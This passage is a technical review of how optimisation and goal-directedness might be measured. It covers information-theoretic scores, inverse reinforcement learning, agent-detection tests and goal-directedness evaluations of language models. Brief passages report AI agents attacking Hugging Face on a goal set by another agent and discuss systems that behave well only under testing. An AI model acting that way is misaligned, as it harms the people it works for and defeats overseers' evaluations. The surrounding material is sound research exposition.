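The choice of default distribution matters more than any of these. If the default makes a ball equally likely to be anywhere in a valley, finding it at the bottom scores many bits. If the default includes gravity, the score is close to zero. A bottle cap also scores well if the default is an uncapped bottle, a result Filan thought absurd. So the choice of default, rather than the measure itself, determines which of these systems count as optimisers.

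The score depends on the range of possibilities, even when the task stays the same. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest number it can, and it prints zero. With a uniform default, it scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 if it has room for twenty, though the second task is no harder.

A natural measure compares the outcome with what would have happened without the optimiser, but this default is often hard to specify. For example, a passenger whose friend is driving to an airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any single turn but can confidently predict the arrival. To score the driver, the passenger has to imagine a car that turns at random at each junction while everything else stays the same. This requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent, so the measure is better suited to checking a suspected optimiser than to finding one.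 One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* went further and called the default "the entire problem", since knowing that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert is most of what a measure of difficulty should provide.

Other readers worried that the score depends on the observer's ignorance. An engineer who fully understands a machine is never surprised by what it does, so it seems the engineer would have to conclude that it never optimises. The reply is that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimiser was present, and this does not change when the engineer learns that there is one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the measure still depends on somebody's beliefs about a hypothetical world, which the critics found a strange basis for something that is supposed to be a fact about machines.

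Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser exists. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimiser in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits counts against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimiser compared with how probable it is without one, and the score measures only the second probability. Rafi and Greenland caution that the bits in their own version count against the hypothesis and its background assumptions taken together. The same is true here, so a high score may mean only that the background assumptions left out something such as gravity.

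### Adding utilities

Because Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, it can favour an action with lower expected utility. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while a gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes scores 0.79 bits on average. The gamble's expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the guaranteed outcome.

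The obvious remedy is to use the utilities themselves, but a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every utility, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change any choice, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimisation either. Altair's early suggestion was to measure the improvement in expected utility as a proportion of its starting value, but adding a constant to every utility changes the result. A rise from 10 to 20 is an improvement of 100%, but after adding 90 to every utility, it becomes a rise from 100 to 110, which is an improvement of 10%.

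*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. The new score is −log₂ of the share of expected utility under the default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0 to 7, the best two supply 13 of the 28 units of utility, so achieving the second best scores 1.11 bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score.

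But the score depends on an outcome that may never happen. Adding a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the second-best outcome's score to 1.996 bits. Under the formula, the worse this imaginary outcome is, the closer the score gets to Yudkowsky's 2 bits, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible compared with their distance from it. The review mistakenly describes the opposite effect, with an imaginary disaster pushing the score arbitrarily low. Either way, an impossible outcome changes the measurement, and here it also erases the information about utility that the repair was meant to add.

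A sequel to the review, also from 2023, set out what a good measure should satisfy. It compares the distribution of outcomes that an action produces with the default, and has six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it the same.
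- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the corresponding average of their scores.

Together these leave very little freedom. By the last requirement, the score must be an average of some number attached to each outcome. That average has to rank actions exactly as expected utility does, and a standard theorem about utility functions then implies that the numbers are themselves utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. The requirement about unchanged expected utility fixes the zero. What remains is

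score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / unit

where the unit may depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. The sequel had a seventh, informal requirement, that the measure be interesting and not weird, and it concludes that the six formal ones more or less just reproduce expected utility. It treats this as moderately strong evidence against the whole search.

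The result doesn't show that measurement is impossible, because some units are more informative than others. One could divide by the standard deviation of utility under the default, as medical researchers do when they report the size of a treatment's effect. Imaginary disasters then don't affect the score, and the best of sixteen draws from a normal distribution scores 1.77 on average. The unit fails only if utility doesn't vary under the default. But these scores aren't in bits and don't add up across unrelated tasks, so they lack the hoped-for analogy with information theory.

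Scott Garrabrant's proposal keeps a connection to information theory by giving up the requirement about averages. It credits an action with the least disturbance to the default distribution that would achieve an equally high expected utility:

score = the smallest KL(p‖p′) among distributions p′ at least as good as the action's

Suppose the default is a fair coin toss and only heads has value. An action that raises the chance of heads to nine in ten scores 0.74 bits. Unnecessary side effects don't raise the score, because the formula measures only the smallest change that would have achieved the same expected utility. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change needed to return to the default level. This meets the other five requirements. Awkwardly, guaranteeing heads scores infinity, because p′ then rules out tails, which has a probability of one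 half under the default. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term would give 1 bit instead. The proposal also scores only distributions, not single outcomes.

### Is an ordering enough?

Altair's approach defines optimisation as moving up an ordering, so it needs no utilities and avoids these difficulties. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from a 2024 research camp, argues that the approach has trouble when chance or time matters. For example, one agent might reach the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, while another nearly always reaches the second best and otherwise the fourth best. The ordering doesn't determine which agent optimises more, because that depends on how much better the best state is than the second best.

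Measuring optimisation over time is difficult even when chance plays no part. States that are only ordered can't be averaged, so an observer can summarise a history only by something like its best, worst or median state. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude any agent that temporarily accepts a worse state to reach a better one. Judging by the final state alone works for a game of fixed length, but in an open-ended setting someone has to choose which state counts as final.

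The available fix is to convert ranks into numbers using a default distribution, which gives Yudkowsky's bits again, and then add them up over time. But the bits then act as a reward, and the best optimiser is whatever maximises total expected reward. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that this casts doubt on the usefulness of a purely ordinal theory.

Altair responded that one never needs to add up a history, because the later state already includes whatever mattered about the earlier ones. If an agent values the memory of a good dinner, that memory is part of its present state. Altair also regards choosing between gambles as a task for agents, whereas gradient descent needs only the downhill direction. This distinction is coherent, but it gives up the comparison that most people want from a measure, since nearly every AI system worth measuring acts under uncertainty.

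### Goals written as probability distributions

Wentworth reaches bits by a different route, turning the utility function itself into a probability distribution. Assume finitely many outcomes and give each a probability that doubles with every unit of utility:

q(x) = 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ / Z

where Z is the sum of 2ᵘ⁽ˣ⁾ over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This q is the goal distribution. The surprise of outcome x to someone who believes q is

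−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Averaging over the outcomes of an action gives the cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who believes q when the action's distribution is the true one:

cross-entropy = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since log₂ Z doesn't depend on the action, any action that maximises expected utility also minimises cross-entropy. An optimiser therefore acts as if it were making the world easy to describe in a code that gives good outcomes short descriptions.

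The goal distribution q assigns probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, which gives them 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits of surprise. An agent that can choose freely will guarantee the best outcome and get 0.81 bits. If it reproduced q instead, it would average 1.38 bits. The name "goal distribution" is therefore slightly misleading, because an unconstrained agent does not try to match q.

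Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the outcomes and their KL divergence from the goal distribution q. The agent can lower it by making the world more predictable or by making the world resemble q. Wentworth is most interested in cases where physics or lack of information prevents the entropy from falling, because the agent can then improve only the resemblance. A commenter on Wentworth's essay showed that the probabilities that serve as goals in Friston's theory have nearly the same form as q, because Friston often obtains them in the same way, by exponentiating a utility function. If utility has no upper limit, as for an agent that always wants one more paperclip, the exponentiated utilities may not add up to a finite total, and Wentworth then has to work with differences in surprise between outcomes.

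None of this gives a scale-independent measure of optimisation in bits. In the example, moving from one outcome to the next better one saves 1 bit. Multiplying the utilities by ten changes none of the agent's choices, but the same move then saves 10 bits. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the bits saved are the units of utility gained, so they are just as arbitrary. Wentworth's derivation allows for this, since it produces a family of goal distributions for each utility function, one for every scale.

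Wentworth nevertheless told a critic that compression, unlike utility, gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is. The critic imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and a person who likes three quarters of them equally and hates the rest. Narrowing the world to the liked states removes only 0.42 bits of uncertainty, however much the person cares. Wentworth accepted the figure and thought it informative, because it shows that the person is easy to satisfy and leaves plenty of room for what others want. But the 0.42 bits come from counting states, as in Yudkowsky's original measure. Under a goal distribution, moving from a hated state to a liked one saves 1 bit if their utilities are 0 and 1, and 100 bits if they are 0 and 100.

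## Can a system's goal be read from its behaviour?

The measures of optimisation that use bits or utilities need somebody to supply the objective first. That is easy for a chess program, because its programmers wrote the objective down. Nobody wrote one down for a mouse, a person or a trained neural network, so an observer has to infer it from what the system does. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that attempts this, by looking for the reward that the behaviour maximises.

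### Too many goals fit

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards only that behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is also consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Some of this ambiguity does little harm. Doubling every reward changes no choices, so the scale doesn't matter. Experiments can remove more of the ambiguity if the agent chooses optimally, because its choices in enough different environments gradually reveal its goal. But people don't choose optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore models a person as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the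 policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a host offers a guest tea or coffee every morning, and the guest always takes tea. At least three accounts fit.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | takes the drink with the higher reward |
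| −1 | 0 | takes the drink with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | takes tea whatever the rewards |

If a guest chooses tea over coffee every morning, the guest may prefer tea and choose what they prefer, or prefer coffee and always choose what they like less. A host who wants to please the guest should serve tea if the first account is right and coffee if the second is. Watching the guest for more mornings won't settle which is right, and neither will offering new drinks or changing the prices. The second account reverses both the rewards and the planner, which turns rewards into choices, so both accounts predict the same choice in every situation.

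Armstrong and Mindermann also show how much reward can be lost because of this ignorance. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and a guest's reward is −1 for tea and 1 for coffee. A host who serves tea loses 2, the worst possible result. Tossing a coin to choose the drink limits the expected loss to 1, whichever drink the guest prefers. In general, for any policy the host follows, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

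### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor doesn't help to rule out accounts that seem needlessly complicated, such as one in which a guest wants coffee and always gets it wrong. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Running an account's planner on its reward function must produce the policy, so the account can't be much simpler than the policy. Each account in the table is nearly as simple as the policy, because a program can build it from the policy with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of a person is longer, because it also has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes. The razor therefore selects the empty accounts. The first account is sensible for the guest, but for a gambler who loses money every week and regrets it, the short account is that the gambler wants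 those losses. The razor also can't separate a realistic account from its opposite, because reversing the signs of the planner and the reward function takes only a few more instructions.

Program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true account is a single digit, but only if they already knew the true account. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such a language is possible and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions.

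A system's beliefs also make its goal hard to infer from its behaviour. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we can't infer both a goal and a world model from behaviour, because many pairings of the two would produce the same behaviour. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a map that mislabels the motorway as the customer's address, or it may be aiming for the motorway.

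### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system's goal is real to the extent that assuming it predicts the system's behaviour well, so an observer need not look for a hidden fact behind the behaviour. Assuming a goal is part of what he called the intentional stance, in which the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. An observer can also predict a system from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what its designer built it to do (the design stance).

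Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss several of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat the room when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They add the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

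The stance deals with the trivial utility function, which predicts nothing until the observer has already seen the behaviour. It also makes the guest less puzzling, because all three accounts predict tea and a host who only wants to predict the guest needn't choose between them. But if the planner changed so that the guest became better at getting what they wanted, the first account would predict tea and the second would predict coffee. This difference matters for AI systems because developers keep making them more capable.

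Levine thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Their goal came from another AI agent rather than any human.

### Agent or device?

"Predicts well" needs a standard of comparison, and Orseau and colleagues supply one. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds, then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

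P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and M_device is the same for the devices.

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions were tables giving the next move for each combination of the last move and what was directly ahead. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ such tables, before allowing for random errors. The surprise of each movement, in nats, was as follows.

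| Movement | Agent descriptions | Device descriptions | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 72.0 | 83.5 | agent |
| 100 random steps | 144.1 | 141.6 | device |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 nats gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy path gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was much harder to reach. Neither kind of description fits the random steps well, but the formula only compares the two and can't reject both, so it gives a 92% probability of a device.

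Changing what the observer assumes about agents can also reverse the result. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Agent descriptions with a fixed goal had a surprise of 92.1 nats, against 64.5 for device descriptions, so the triangle looked like a device. Agent descriptions that allowed the goal to change had a surprise of 30.3 nats, which made the triangle look like an agent.

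A more general version considers every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. But one of the device programs is an interpreter that can run any agent description. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can be. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of each goal twice, which may restore the balance but has no other justification.

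### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the Bayesian comparison might wrongly classify a rock blocking a pipe as an agent, because the rock happens to be the right size to stop the water and the comparison considers only what a system actually does. The comparison also struggles with a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of the choice is already too short for a goal to shorten it. *Discovering Agents* instead proposes a test of adaptation, in which an agent is something that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm passes this test if it would change its prices on learning that customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock fails because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

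Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice reverses most of its moves.

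Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of the mouse's final position, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choices have no effect at all, it should stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still responds, something other than the outcome must link its choices to the cheese.

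Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels the decisions and goals in a causal model, and prove that the labels are correct under certain assumptions. Any agents must respond optimally to every change, break ties consistently and be able to learn of each change. The experimenter must also be able to alter every mechanism. These conditions are demanding outside a small simulation, and under weaker ones the algorithm may find agents where there are none.

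By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody swapped the heater for a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Likewise, a trained policy is generally not an agent once its parameters are fixed, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever created it.

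The result is awkward to apply to language-model agents, whose parameters are usually fixed but which respond to what they read. Arghal and colleagues also gave their grid-walking agent mazes where a locked door blocked the goal. The agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, whereas it usually left the key alone when there was no door. Because the door changed the effect of having the key, a researcher could say either that the agent adapted its policy or that a single fixed policy received two different maps.

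### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to the causal test. The test requires somebody to label certain variables as mechanisms, and the same mouse passes or fails depending on the labels. The paper returns to Dennett's criterion and measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U.

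This requires a model of an agent that pursues U imperfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. For a single decision, the probability of action d in situation s is then

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × expected utility of d in s) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β represents competence. At zero the choice is random, at large positive values the best action is nearly certain, and at large negative values the worst action is. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

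MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average E is over what the system actually does. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and finding it is worth 1 and missing it −1. A mouse on dry ground moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also moves towards it with probability 0.8, which requires e²ᵝ = 4 and so β = 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a blind guess. The MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. It would be 1 bit for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and zero for one that moves at random.

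Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, so MEG avoids the scale problem in Wentworth's goal distributions. MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence. However, a mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. This assumes that a system doesn't systematically act against its own goals, which is the sort of assumption the host lacked.

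The problem of the trivial utility function recurs if U can depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining U over consequences, such as where the mouse ends up. They also prove that if a system can influence next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore find evidence of the longer-term goal without waiting a week.

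The experiments used a grid of forty squares with a cliff and a gusting wind. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the real reward, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did.

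The gap was larger for imperfect policies. One that made a random move a tenth of the time scored 2.4 on the real reward and 26.1 on the utility function that the algorithm found. This is probably because the formula is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rare, whereas this policy moved at random as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. A high score can therefore show that a system's behaviour has a pattern even when the algorithm has found the wrong goal.

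The score also covers only the situations in which researchers observe the system. In CoinRun's training levels, where the coin was always at the far right, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would predict the agent's behaviour about equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG in deliberately altered environments, which would combine their approach with the causal test.

### Tests on language models

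In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues separate a model's effort from its ability with the formula

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

If random choices produce a 15 cm tower and a model is able to build an 18 cm one, it scores 2/3 for building one of 17 cm. A less capable model can still score 1 by building the tallest tower it can.

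The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks in a simulated world of blocks. Each setting had three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and was run 30 times.

- Information gathering: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but readings are typically off by about 10%.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
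- Plan and execute: work out the same division and then build it, although one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers gave it each part of the task separately. For information gathering, they asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

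Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on information gathering and the combined task was too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another, a difference far smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but instead built towers that were not the best possible.

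Longer conversations don't fully explain the shortfall on the whole task. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one by one in a single conversation than they did on the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

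A model that stops measuring early may not be trying hard, or it may be pursuing a second goal that it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. They queried the models in March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents. Arghal and colleagues studied a newer model, but on a different task and without adjusting for ability in this way.

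### The sceptical case

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their first example is a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. The MEG is zero, but they point out that zero is also the highest score available, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because adding cheese to the grid would provide the missing evidence about whether the mouse is searching for it.

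Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can test any one of these distinctions by swapping the cheese for something else, much as the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. But however many distinctions are tested, finer ones always remain.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in one grid, each of which can see what the other does. The best move for one then depends on how the other reasons, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well somebody's model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

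In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer. A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues also say. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having that goal. A system that follows a fixed rule linking inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

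Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to later work.

### Does a stated objective make the measure objective?

A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective. A car's speed depends on a frame, but everyone who measures it relative to the road gets the same answer. Similarly, anyone who accepts MacDermott and colleagues' variables, utility function and model of mistakes will calculate 0.28 bits for the mouse. The number measures how well a particular assumption predicts the mouse's behaviour.

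Some frames are also better than others. If one observer allows agents to change goals and another doesn't, they can both predict the triangle's next twenty moves and compare the results. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing between frames, so "arbitrary" seems too strong a word. But the comparison with speed is limited, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for goal-directedness. Without them, a score of 5 bits in one set of variables can't be compared with a score of 3 bits in another.

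The reply works best when somebody already suspects a particular goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that may be trying to change its users' preferences. A researcher can measure those preferences and test how well the goal of changing them predicts the system's recommendations. A low score wouldn't rule out other goals, since the system might be strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure.

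No choice of frame helps if a system behaves differently in tests than in real use. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. An observer who assumed it had the wanted goal would then predict its behaviour perfectly throughout the test. Checking whether a model's stated preferences are consistent wouldn't rule this out, since its answers are also behaviour. Arghal and colleagues therefore combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the network.

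## Does reliable success require information about the world?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour and a description of its environment to infer its goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take the goals as given and use the behaviour to infer how the environment works. This is possible only if the agent needed information about the environment to achieve its goals, and researchers have long disagreed about whether agents need it. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot can act intelligently without an internal model of its surroundings, because it can always look at them directly.

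### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper is its conclusion: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes a system's state and responds to it, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

The proof shows that the simplest good regulator does not choose its responses at random. Suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Always giving one of those responses would make the outcome more predictable, so the best regulator never tosses the coin. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the coin toss adds needless complexity, so the simplest good regulator does without it. That regulator therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns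 one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

However, the rule may assign the same response to every state. A wedge that holds a door still in any wind is a perfect regulator, but its only response is to stay in place. Richens and colleagues conclude that the theorem shows only that a good regulator has a deterministic policy, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model.

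### Doing better than a blind policy

Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones can reduce it further, but only by picking up the incoming sound and producing its inverse. So success may show that a system has information, but only if no system without that information could do as well. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem of this kind in 2004.

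In their setting, the world starts in a random state X, a policy takes an action A, and the world ends in a state Y. A blind policy chooses its action independently of X, either by always doing the same thing or by choosing at random. Let B be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Then for every policy

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where H is entropy and I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. Each bit of entropy reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the starting state.

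The proof in *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, uses H(X | A), the average uncertainty about X that remains once the action A is known.

1. Consider only the occasions when the policy takes a particular action a. On those occasions X has the distribution P(X | a), and the result is the same as if a blind policy that always takes a had started from that distribution.
2. No blind policy can reduce entropy by more than B, so H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ B.
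3. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B.
4. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), and H(X | A) − H(Y) ≤ B.
5. Adding I(X; A), which is H(X) − H(X | A), to both sides gives the theorem.

A guessing game shows how the bound works. A computer randomly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

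A blind player can do no better than enter something like 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, never 11111, and each of the other thirty strings with probability 1/32, so its entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who can see some of the digits copies those and enters 1 for the rest.

| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Information the bound guarantees (bits) |
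|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column is low because B covers every starting distribution, including ones that never occur in the game. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who entered 11111 would always get 00000, which removes one bit of entropy. B is therefore 1 bit here, although a blind player in the actual game removes only 0.06. A player who sees three digits removes 0.89 bits, which is less than B, so the theorem can't show that this player has seen anything.

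An observer can get a stronger guarantee from the bound by changing the conditions. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits always matches and removes all 4 bits, which guarantees at least 3 bits of information. An observer who also knows the player's actions can skip step 4 and use H(Y | A) instead of H(Y). In the original game this guarantees 3.06 bits, but such an observer could probably calculate the mutual information directly.

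The theorem would be false if it used the simpler comparison with a blind player who faces the same starting distribution. *Proof Explained* describes a harsher game in which a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer starts with one of two such strings, with equal probability. A player who can tell which it is removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time and adds 2.48 bits. Under the simpler bound, the informed player could remove at most −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that player actually removes 1 bit.

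The converse of the theorem is false, because a player can have information and misuse it. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the string but never matches it.

### Goals other than predictability

Low entropy describes most goals poorly, since a policy that reliably leads to disaster also makes the world predictable. Some goals also require unpredictability. For example, a poker player who always plays the same hand in the same way is easy to beat. A 2026 extension of the theorem therefore replaces entropy with a goal distribution g, which specifies how probable each outcome should be. Wentworth builds similar distributions from utility functions.

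For each starting state, a policy produces some distribution of outcomes P. Its loss is KL(g‖P), averaged over starting states. The extension compares the policy with a blurred copy, which takes each action equally often overall but ignores the state. It shows that

loss of the blurred copy − loss of the policy ≤ I(X; A) + correction

The correction is needed because the left side is an average over the outcomes that the goal calls for, whereas the mutual information limits the average of the same quantity over the outcomes that the policy produces. When the policy meets its goal exactly, the two averages are equal and the correction is zero.

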